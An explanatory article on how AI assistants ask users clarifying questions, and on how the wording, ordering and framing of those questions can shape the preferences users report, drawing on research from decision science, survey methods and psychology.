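# Leading questions and preference construction when AI systems ask users what they want

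## How an assistant's questions become a picture of what the user wants

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants, by asking them or having them choose, in order to act on the answer. Doctors, architects and travel agents do some version of it, and AI assistants now do too. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language, and many can also search, book, buy or write code for the user. Before answering or acting, an assistant may ask a clarifying question to fill in what the request left open.

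The assistant then relies on the user's few replies to judge what the user wants. When it plans a trip, for example, it treats them as a record of preferences the user already had, and often they are. But people also construct preferences while they answer, from whatever considerations they have in mind at that moment, and then the way a question is asked can affect the answer.

### Why assistants ask

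People leave things out of their requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature over many steps and writes a long report. They compared 203 pairs of first and final wordings from conversations in which a researcher reworded the question after getting an answer. In 176 pairs, the final wording added something missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added limits such as a period or place, 37% added precise technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer. The rate of omissions is surely lower for requests in general, because the sample includes only conversations in which someone tried again.

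An assistant that meets such a gap can guess silently, state its guess, or ask. Wen and colleagues removed details from existing research questions and gave three agents both versions. The reports on the stripped questions met the original need less well, though their citations were just as reliable. The agents mostly answered without any sign that they had noticed the missing details. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued, and they rarely asked.

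A wrong guess does more harm once the assistant can act on it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). It lists clarifying questions among the safeguards.

How much is a question worth? Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, take their answer from decision theory. Write U(y) for the worth of an outcome y to the user, h for the conversation so far, a for the question and o for the user's answer. The value of asking is then

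V(a | h) = E[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

where E stands for an average over the possibilities, the outermost one over the answers the user might give. In words, it is the expected worth of the best plan after the answer, minus the expected worth of the best plan now. Take a user who wants help planning a week's holiday. Suppose the assistant thinks a beach week and a walking week equally likely to suit, and that the right kind is worth 10 to the user and the wrong kind 4. Planning either one now is worth 7 on average. After a truthful answer the plan is worth 10, so the question is worth 3, less the bother of answering it. A question whose answer would leave the plan as it was is worth nothing.

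People also seem to like an assistant that asks clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people asked two versions of a Google model a health question of their own, in random order. One version included clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, the other in 8%. In a side-by-side comparison, participants preferred the questioning version for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its fit to their situation and its understanding of their goal. They were neutral on ease, efficiency and which version they would choose next time. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the preference.

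### How a language model comes to ask

The simplest way to get a language model to ask questions is to tell it to. Li, Tamkin and colleagues named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2023). They give the model a description of the task and a record of every question and answer so far, and instruct it to write a "bite-sized" question that covers new ground and whose answer would reveal the most. After the user answers, the process repeats with that answer added to the record. The researchers tried three forms of question: concrete cases for the user to judge (would you read this article?), yes-or-no questions, and open-ended questions.

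The GATE study involved 388 people, five minutes of elicitation each, and three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some participants answered GATE questions. Others wrote a description of their preferences unaided or, for the articles, labelled ready-made examples. All participants then judged new cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted those judgments from the elicitation record alone. The main score rewarded methods that produced good predictions early. On that score, open-ended questions did better than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about the same for the bread question. Their lead was less certain when only the final predictions were compared, so part of GATE's advantage was speed.

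The unaided descriptions give a clue to why questions help. People who had written one about articles rated how well it covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the actual articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu.

Other researchers train a model to ask questions, usually by hiding something from it. Pranav M R and colleagues removed some of the details from detailed descriptions of photographs, then had a small open model question a simulated user, a second language model that could see the full description. The small model then wrote its own description, and its training reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. With a simulated user that answered every question, that share was 28% before training and 78% after. When the trained model had to write without asking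 anything, it recovered 14%, about the same as the untrained model, so nearly all of the gain came from the questions.

The skill carried over to real people. The researchers showed 76 participants a photograph and had them try to reproduce it with an image generator, sometimes with the trained model asking the questions and sometimes with the untrained one. With the trained model, the images came closer to the photograph, participants gave an average of 2.81 answers instead of 4.90, and rounds took about 440 seconds instead of 534. The experiment only compared a good questioner with a poor one, and every participant had a picture to describe, whereas the researchers acknowledge that people who delegate a task are often unsure what they want or still changing their minds.

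In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google removed facts from written profiles of people's film tastes, from the most specific to the most general. They then trained a model to ask for those facts in reverse order, so that it asks about genre before directors. A holiday planner trained this way would ask about the kind of holiday first, then the town, then the hotel.

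### One exchange, taken apart

Suppose a user types "Help me plan a week's holiday in September." The assistant asks whether they want a relaxing week at a beach resort, a city break or a walking holiday, and adds that it will look at beach resorts if they have no preference. The user picks the beach. The assistant asks whether they want an all-inclusive hotel, and the user says that would probably be easiest. The assistant notes that the user wants an all-inclusive beach holiday and starts looking for hotels. The assistant has made a choice at six points in this exchange, though nothing in it is odd or sinister.

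The assistant chose what to ask about. It could have begun with the budget, who else is coming, or what went wrong last year. Room for questions is also limited. Anthropic, for example, lets its assistant Claude ask a user one to four multiple-choice questions at a time when Claude needs direction.

Then there is wording. "Relaxing" belongs to the beach resort in this question, and the other two holidays get no adjective at all.

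Even a neutrally worded question can come with a lopsided list of options, because of what the list includes and how it is ordered. Here, the list leaves out camping and a week at home, and it puts the beach first. In the Claude feature, the model writes both the question and its two to four options, and the developer of the surrounding app may add an "Other" box for free text. Whether users can give an answer that isn't on the list therefore depends partly on the developer, who has never seen the list.

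The default is what happens if the person says nothing. In the holiday exchange, the default is beach resorts, which the assistant states as an assumption. Claude's feature instead pauses the program until the person answers. Silence is also hard to interpret. In an earlier round of the health study by Sayres and colleagues, only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions. Several said they had not always noticed the questions or had not thought them essential, and one thought they were rhetorical.

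After the user's first answer, the assistant can ask for more detail or return to broader questions. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an openly available model, it tended to ask for more detail. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and got questions about it for more than ten turns. When they asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about how running builds resilience for emergencies.

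In the last step, the assistant summarizes the user's answers and acts on the summary. The user's "That would probably be easiest" has become "wants" in the summary. The hotel search starts from this summary, so the user's hesitation is lost unless they see the summary and object. In the photograph study, participants saw the resulting image but never the description that the model wrote from their answers to produce it.

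### Comparing two versions of a question

Varying any one of these choices and comparing the answers can show whether it matters. Survey researchers do this with a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Suppose 2,000 people ask for help with a holiday, and a random half see the beach first on the list while the other half see it last. Because the split is random, both halves should contain about the same mix of beach lovers and walkers. If 50% of the first half and 42% of the second choose the beach, and that gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the order of the list must have caused it.

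That gap is 8 percentage points. It is also a 19% increase, since 8 is 19% of 42, and quoting only the 19% makes the effect sound larger.

Percentage points are of little use for comparing a study of choices with a study of satisfaction ratings, so researchers use a standardised effect size, d. It is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before each reply, and the other half were asked none. Those who answered questions felt better understood and checked the replies less. They accepted 60% of replies unchanged, against 46% in the other group. Dividing this 14-point gap by 35, the midpoint of the two groups'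 standard deviations of 34 and 36 points, gives 0.4, which matches the published d of 0.38 up to rounding. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A split ballot can show that the form of a question changed the answers, but not which version came nearer the truth or which people changed their answers. If equal numbers of people shift in opposite directions, the totals stay the same. The same limits apply to a check that Li and colleagues ran on GATE. Worried that a model's questions might change people's preferences, they compared the judgments of participants who had answered such questions with those of participants who had written their own descriptions. For each test case, the share saying yes was similar in both groups, and the researchers saw no effect. But the description-writing group had at most 30 people per subject, so the share for any one case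 could easily be ten points off by chance. The check is evidence against a large shift in a common direction, but it doesn't rule out smaller shifts or shifts that differ from person to person.

### Measuring a want, or helping to make one

In the holiday exchange, the assistant would write the same summary for two people who picked the beach for different reasons. One had been looking forward to the beach since January, so the assistant's question revealed a preference they already had. The other knew only that they wanted a week off, and picked the beach after reading the three options because they liked the sound of "relaxing".

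Most of the methods above are designed for users whose preferences are already settled. The formula for the value of a question treats U as fixed before anyone asks, and the answer as information about it. The simulated users in both training schemes answer from a complete file, and in the film study they say they don't know when the file doesn't cover the question. Training this way includes no users whose preferences form in response to the model's questions. *Beyond expert users* (2026) starts with users who are still forming their preferences, and argues that agents should help users construct preferences as well as elicit them. In its shopping test, where users' preferences develop during the conversation, GPT-5.2 reached 57.0% accuracy when clarifying questions were enough to bring out the preferences, and 27.7% when some preferences called for other kinds of help.

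Helping people decide what they want is an ordinary service, but an assistant that does so while believing it is only recording their preferences will credit them with choices that were partly its own. One way to test whether a question measured a preference or helped create it is to ask again in a different form. An existing preference should mostly stay the same when the question is reworded or the options are reordered, but one that the question helped create may change. This is hard to test on a single user because people like to be consistent, and someone who has just chosen a beach holiday may choose it again for that reason alone. A split ballot avoids this problem by giving the two versions to different people.

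## Preferences that are formed in the asking

The user who had been looking forward to the beach since January has a stored preference, a ranking that existed before the question. Another user has a stored preference too but misreports it, perhaps because they misread the question or thought a walking holiday sounded more respectable. Both users wanted something before anyone asked, and the assistant can be right or wrong about what it was.

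A constructed preference is one the user forms while answering rather than recalls. A user who has never compared a beach week with a walking week may rank them on the spot by considering the heat, the price and the blisters they got last year. The answer is sincere, and the assistant learns something from it, because it draws on real experience such as the blisters.

An assistant learns less from a user's answer when the user has a non-attitude, meaning no real opinion on the question. For example, if an assistant asks which of two travel insurers users prefer, many who have no idea how the two differ will name one anyway. They do so because the question seems to require a choice, so their answers don't reflect their views on insurers.

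*Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2005) lists four steps in answering a question about preferences: specifying the question, understanding its terms, working out a value for that question from more general basic values, and expressing the value to others. Someone with a stored preference did the third step earlier, someone who constructs a preference does it on the spot, and someone with a non-attitude skips it. Misreports usually come from errors at the second or fourth step.

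In a 1991 article, Fischhoff described two extreme views of people's values. In one, people already have a worked-out value for anything a researcher might ask about, while in the other they have a few basic values and must derive the rest. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) give a reason to lean towards the second view: nobody can know what they want in every possible situation.

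### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If people simply reported preferences they already had, two fair ways of asking should produce the same ranking. Economists call this procedure invariance, and the best-known evidence against it comes from a pair of gambles. The safe bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost equal, at $3.95 for the safe bet (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the long shot (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2).

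In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students six pairs of bets like this one and asked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. No money changed hands. The answers across all students and pairs were as follows.

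| | Priced the safe bet higher | Priced the long shot higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but when they did, they usually later put a higher price on the long shot. This mismatch is called a preference reversal, and 127 of the 173 students showed it every time they chose a safe bet.

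Random slips don't explain the reversals. Suppose that a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, and that everyone sometimes slips, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for the p that would produce the four percentages in the table and found that p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never larger than 0.25. The students weren't indifferent either. They rated the strength of their preference at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, both for the safe-bet choices they later reversed and for those they didn't.

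Lichtenstein and Slovic favor the explanation that pricing and choosing make people look at different things. Someone who has to price a bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, the larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize had no bearing on their choices (−0.03). The amount people could lose affected their choices but not their prices. Students in that experiment named the most they would pay for a bet, which kept their prices lower. Reversals were less common, at 27% of cases, with 13% going the opposite way.

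A third experiment used real money, a roulette wheel and 14 students, who went through every bet three times before giving final answers. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 all three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the near-certain bet. A seller could charge him 550 points for the long shot, let him swap it for the bet he prefers, and buy that bet back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the seller could repeat the trick. The experimenter explained this to students who would not revise their answers after gentler persuasion. Of the 11 interviewed, six changed something early on, three gave way after hearing about the trick, and two insisted that their original answers were how they felt.

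*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that Lichtenstein and Slovic then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where patrons also reversed their preferences. For one pair of bets, Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, reports that 87% of the people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. According to the review, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They designed their experiments around thirteen criticisms, including that people might behave oddly for psychologists, but still found the reversals.

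Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. In another experiment that Slovic reviews, people compared two highway safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in whatever number would make the two equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. An assistant might therefore book different rooms for the same person depending on whether it asks "which of these hotels?" or "how much extra would the sea view be worth to you?"

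A reversal shows that at least one of the two answers didn't come straight from a stored ranking, but not which one. A later study by Slovic and two colleagues traced nearly two-thirds of the reversals it analysed to people pricing the long shot above the amount of cash they would take instead of it in a direct choice. Slovic warns that this doesn't mean choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it, since "overpricing" only describes the direction of the gap between price and choice.

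Slovic favours a different reading, which he illustrates with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says that they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire has the best account of preferences, at least where a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job, a home or a surgical treatment. His argument therefore allows that people may already have settled preferences about simple, familiar things, such as taking their coffee black.

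### Answers drawn from a mixed bag

Asking the same question again later is another way to find out whether people had a preference to report. In the late 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. Converse found in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that, on a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side the second time, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

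If people had been changing their minds between interviews, those changes would have added up, and answers four years apart would have differed more than answers two years apart. They did not, and Converse could predict people's third answers from their first as well as from their second. This suggested to him that the public contained two groups, people with a fixed view and people whose answers were effectively random. The two-group model fitted almost perfectly for a question on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity, and he estimated that under 20% of people had real views on it. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse allowed that a few people had really changed their minds on those. He later called the random answers non-attitudes.

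The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that people may have steady views that vague questions measure badly. Converse had considered a similar possibility, and found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. So the questions worked well enough for people who cared, although this doesn't show that everyone else was guessing.

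In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argues that most people hold a mix of conflicting considerations on an issue rather than a single opinion, and that they answer from whichever ones are on their mind when asked.

A simplified example shows how much the question can affect the answer. Say a user has ten considerations about a September holiday, six favouring the beach and four favouring walking. If they think of three at random and go with the majority, they will answer "the beach" 67% of the time. Now suppose the question mentions one of the beach considerations, such as how relaxing it is, so that this one is certain to be among the three. The chance of "the beach" rises to 83%, even though the user's ten considerations haven't changed. If the question mentions one of the walking considerations instead, the chance falls to 42%.

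On this picture, an assistant could still be right or wrong about the user. It could correctly estimate the mix as six to four, a weak preference for the beach, but it would be wrong to record "wants a beach holiday" after one draw.

### Consistency without an earlier preference

Consistent answers don't prove that a preference was there from the start. Converse pointed out that some people who answer at random will give the same answer three times running. If his two-group model held for the typical question, on which 13 in 20 people took the same side twice, 30% of people would have fixed views and 70% would be guessing, because 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. A quarter of the guessers, or 17.5% of everyone, would take the same side all three times. More than a third of the people who answered consistently all three times would therefore have had no view.

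A person's first answer can be close to arbitrary, and their later answers can then be consistent with it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec named this pattern coherent arbitrariness in a 2003 paper. They showed business students several products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to buy. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

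Almost all the students, whatever their digits, offered more for the keyboard than for the cordless trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The order of their prices was sensible, but the level depended partly on a meaningless number. A researcher who checked only whether a student's prices were consistent with each other would have concluded that the student knew what the items were worth to them.

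The size of the effect is disputed. In a 2012 paper, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for common consumer goods and none for simple lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) re-ran another of the original experiments, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise. The effect was much smaller than in the original and could have been due to chance. It would be unwise to assume that any arbitrary number can triple what a user is willing to pay. But the warning about consistency doesn't depend on the size of the effect, and Converse's guessers support it without any anchoring.

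Suppose an assistant asks a user about hotels, then checks the answer with three follow-up questions and finds that the replies all agree. The agreement is good evidence that the user now has a preference the assistant can act on, but much weaker evidence that the user had that preference before the first question.

### The case for preferences that were already there

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later developed the most complete defence of the older view. His "discovered preference hypothesis" of 1996 holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. In his account, people's early answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and confused, but become consistent when the stakes are real, the choice is repeated and people see the results. On this view, experiments that record people's first attempts mostly measure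 inexperience.

There is good evidence that experience can make people's choices more consistent. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets where people repeated the task, saw the outcomes and paid heavily for inconsistency. In a 2003 paper, List found something similar outside the laboratory. He gave people at a sports-card show one of two items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Because he had assigned the items at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, apparently because they had grown attached to the item they were given, but close to half of the professional dealers swapped. Dealers seem to have learned to ignore which item they happen to own, although it's also possible that people who never had this attachment are the ones who become dealers.

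The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated how far preferences are constructed. Experimenters typically offer a few options they designed and show that they can move people from one to another. Such experiments reveal little about what Simonson calls inherent preferences, which are stable tastes that lie dormant until a person encounters the right thing. For example, someone who tries a firm pillow for the first time may prefer firm pillows from then on, without a questionnaire having created that preference.

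All three arguments carry weight, but they apply to different users. 

Plott's and List's evidence concerns people who make the same kind of choice many times and live with the results. It fits a user who reorders groceries every week better than one planning a first trip to Japan or choosing between two treatments, who gets one attempt and often no clear feedback. Even when people do get practice, it might teach them to be consistent without revealing preferences they already had. An experiment could test this by asking different groups different first questions and then letting them practise. If practice reveals existing preferences, the groups should come to make similar choices. If each group instead becomes consistent around its own starting point, practice has only made people more consistent in preferences that the first question began to form.

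Simonson's argument is about what will suit a person. A user may have no preference between beach and walking holidays, yet still get bored after a few days on a beach. The assistant can accurately record a user's sincere answer and still be wrong about what will suit them.

### Ratings that train AI systems

Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have worked hard on how to combine these ratings but have rarely asked whether they express preferences at all. They sort ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, genuine preferences and measurement artifacts. Measurement artifacts result from a failure in the measurement, such as a rater misunderstanding the task, and so resemble misreports.

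Four proposed consistency tests aim to tell the types apart. The first has a rater score the same item again later, and the second has them score a reworded version with the same meaning. The third swaps the order of two replies. The fourth compares a rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, scores within about 15 points of each other count as agreement. Low agreement on repeated items points to non-attitudes, and low agreement on reworded ones points to constructed preferences. None of the tests detects a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

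Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first test on PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of conversations with AI models. They found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

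These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting. But an accidental rating would produce the same inconsistency. Since they examined only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

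The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases the rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they were more than 30 apart. These large gaps occurred in 5% of cases for a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, and in 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. In a third pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but an ordinary split ballot would have missed this because the two versions had almost the same average score, 48 and 49.

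The most quoted figure in the paper is that leaving out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. Here, "inconsistent" means that a person's scores vary widely across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Someone who thinks one privacy question is innocent and another is dangerous will look inconsistent by this measure, though they may be responding to real differences between the questions.

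The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so the choice of raters matters. But in the paper's appendix, which simulates verdicts from panels of five raters, the verdict flips on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half votes and on 11 when only the less consistent half does. Any change of panel seems to flip some verdicts. The result shows that verdicts from small panels are fragile, but not that a fifth of them rested on preferences that nobody had.

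Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey of 15 people. Two pairs of reworded requests produced average shifts of 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one pair. Yet only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, and with so few participants, neither is strong evidence.

### An hour of questions

If people already have preferences before they are asked, a long conversation should reveal many of them. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this with 46 adults in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A language model interviewed each participant in writing for about an hour, asking ten open questions on different areas of their psychology and then three to five follow-ups tailored to their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas by choosing between courses of action that traded one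 value or obligation against another. A second model, GPT-5, tried to predict those choices from the interview.

The model got 40.0% right with information about the person and 39.2% without it. Guessing whatever most other participants had chosen got 40.7%. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and standard follow-up questions, the tailored questions gave no reliable advantage.

Su and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out where the predictions went wrong. For 85% of the 453 errors it examined, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. In a separate pass, it read the transcripts without knowing the answers and found relevant material for about half of the dilemmas, nearly all of it indirect. Only nine of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma came with an explicit statement about that kind of situation.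 The follow-ups did help the model guess people's self-reported personality types, raising its accuracy from 33% to 54%. People had described their values and temperament, but those descriptions weren't enough to determine what they would do in the dilemmas.

That is roughly what Fischhoff's account would predict, because on that account participants already had basic values and worked out the specific preference when they met the dilemma. But the result would be the same if people had firm views on the dilemmas and the interviewer never asked about them. As Su and colleagues acknowledge, agents built from two-hour interviews in an earlier study reproduced people's answers to attitude surveys fairly well, so interviews do capture some of what people think. To decide between the two explanations, one would need to know how often participants would give the same answer twice, but the study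 put each dilemma to each person only once. If many of them would have chosen differently a week later, an interview of any length could not have made the predictions much better.

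## Leading questions: wording, presupposition and the pull towards yes

When someone works out an answer on the spot, the question is one of the things they have in mind. A leading question suggests a particular answer through its form. The suggestion can come from the wording, from what the question takes for granted or from the approval the questioner signals, and it may be unintentional.

### How a question suggests its answer

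Cairns-Lee, Lawley and Tosey (2022), in *Eliciting Interview Data Cleanly Through Minimising Leading Questions*, complain that interviewing textbooks treat leading questions as one obvious mistake that only beginners make. They check the interviewer's words for terms the interviewee hasn't used, hidden assumptions, and comments that judge an answer. They are writing about research interviews, which aim to hear someone's own account. An assistant will act on the reply, so it helps to classify leading questions slightly differently, into five forms.

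Loaded wording attaches a judgement to one of the answers, as "relaxing" did for the beach resort in the holiday example.

A presupposition is something the user has to accept before they can answer a question. "Which hotel chain do you usually stay with?" presupposes that the user stays in hotels, so someone who rents flats must either correct the assistant or name a chain. Interviewers often ask "How did that make you feel?", which presupposes that the event caused a feeling.

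One-sided framing gives only the reasons for one answer. For example, "Would you like to skip the airport queues and take the train?" doesn't mention that the train takes nine hours.

A request for confirmation supplies the answer and asks only for a yes: "So you'd like somewhere quiet?"

Approval or disapproval of one answer can affect the next. A user who reads "Great choice!" after picking the beach has a small reason not to reconsider. In an example that Cairns-Lee and colleagues take from a research textbook, a teacher mentions having about 100 students, and the interviewer exclaims "100!" and asks whether a relationship with so many is possible. The teacher then starts defending the way they work.

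Asking open questions doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a textbook presents an interview with a young woman about her anger at her grandmother as a model of open-ended interviewing. The interviewer asks what the feeling is like, "that you have to let something out?" She replies that she feels "like it has to come out". Her answer repeats the interviewer's idea, so nobody can tell whether she would have put it that way without the prompt. "Is there anything else about that?" invites a yes or no but suggests hardly anything.

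### Questions that inform and suggest at once

The strictest way to avoid leading people is to build questions only from their own words and a few near-universal ideas, such as one thing happening after another. Cairns-Lee and colleagues call these clean questions. They can work for a researcher, but an AI holiday planner has to introduce new material, because users come to it partly to hear about things they hadn't thought of. Many of its questions will therefore inform users and suggest answers at the same time.

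An assistant might ask a user who is thinking of the Greek islands in late September, "The ferries to the smaller islands stop on 15 September. Would you rather go before then?" This pulls towards earlier dates, but anyone who cares about the smaller islands would want to know about the ferries. One way to test whether the question's form adds to the pull is to state the fact on its own and then ask, "When would you like to go?" If the pull is just as strong, it came from the fact. The assistant might instead ask, "Most people go before the ferries stop, so shall I look at early September?" The plain version would remove the appeal to other people and the ready-made answer, so some of the pull comes from the question's form.

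That test doesn't catch a slanted choice of facts. An assistant that mentions the ferries but not that rooms cost a third less after the 15th tilts the decision without saying anything false. A better check is whether someone who knew both facts and preferred late September would accept the question as fair. People will sometimes disagree about that, which is a reason to treat "leading" as a matter of degree.

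Other cases are easier. The question "You said you can't stand crowds, so shall I leave out August?" rests on an assumption the user supplied, whereas the assistant in the holiday exchange introduced its own assumption when it turned "that would probably be easiest" into "wants".

A leading question can also get a true answer. The user who had been looking forward to the beach since January would say yes to "You'd like the beach, wouldn't you?" and mean it. That yes is weaker evidence than if they had brought up the beach unprompted, because some people who don't want the beach would say yes too.

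### What a single word can do

In the classic experiment on wording, a 1974 study of memory, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. They asked how fast the cars were going when they hit each other, replacing "hit" with a different verb for some students. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The students had little idea of the real speeds, so the verb could easily sway their estimates. On average, they estimated nearly 38 miles per hour for a car going 20, about the same as for cars going 40.

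In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one crash. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question, and 50 no question about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those not asked about speed.

In 1975, Loftus reported an example closer to an assistant's work. She interviewed 40 people about headaches, supposedly for market research. Those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week. With "occasionally" in place of "frequently", the average was 0.7. Few people count their headaches, though they know more about them than about the speed of a filmed car.

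Wording can shift opinions too. In surveys that Tom Smith reviewed in 1987, the share of Americans who thought the government spent too little was about 39 points higher when they were asked about "assistance to the poor" than when they were asked about "welfare". Part of the gap may arise because the two terms bring different programmes to mind, in which case people were answering different questions.

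Not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, but survey answers can change depending on which word the question uses. In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment that asked half the sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. Among those with an opinion, 54% said it should forbid the speeches and 75% said it should not allow them, a gap of 21 points. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, far fewer Americans wanted to restrict the speeches, but the gap was roughly the same size. Many Labs, a 2014 project that re-ran well-known experiments on 36 samples totalling more than 6,000 people, found an even larger effect than Rugg's.

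Bregje Holleman pooled dozens of forbid/allow experiments in 1999 and found the same asymmetry on average, with wide variation between questions. In further studies, she concluded that both wordings measure the same underlying attitude but that "yes, forbid it" sounds more extreme than "no, don't allow it". People with a mildly hostile view therefore say no to both. The wording changes the point at which they answer yes, but not their opinion.

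The wording matters for an assistant even if it doesn't change anyone's mind. A user who is lukewarm about hostels may say no to both "Should I rule out hostels?" and "Would you be happy with a hostel?" The assistant will book a hostel after the first question but not after the second.

### Gains, losses and the question before

A framing effect is a change in choice when the same facts are described differently. In the standard demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the certain programme,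 and only 22% chose it.

Many Labs reproduced the framing effect at about half its original size, which is still fairly large. Researchers disagree about whether the two wordings state the same facts. David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that "200 will be saved" can mean "at least 200", and reported that the effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200". Other researchers have since found framing effects with the ambiguity removed.

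An assistant has to describe the options, and there may be no neutral way to do it. It can say that a refundable fare costs more or that a cheaper fare loses the refund. Both are true, but the user will probably read only one.

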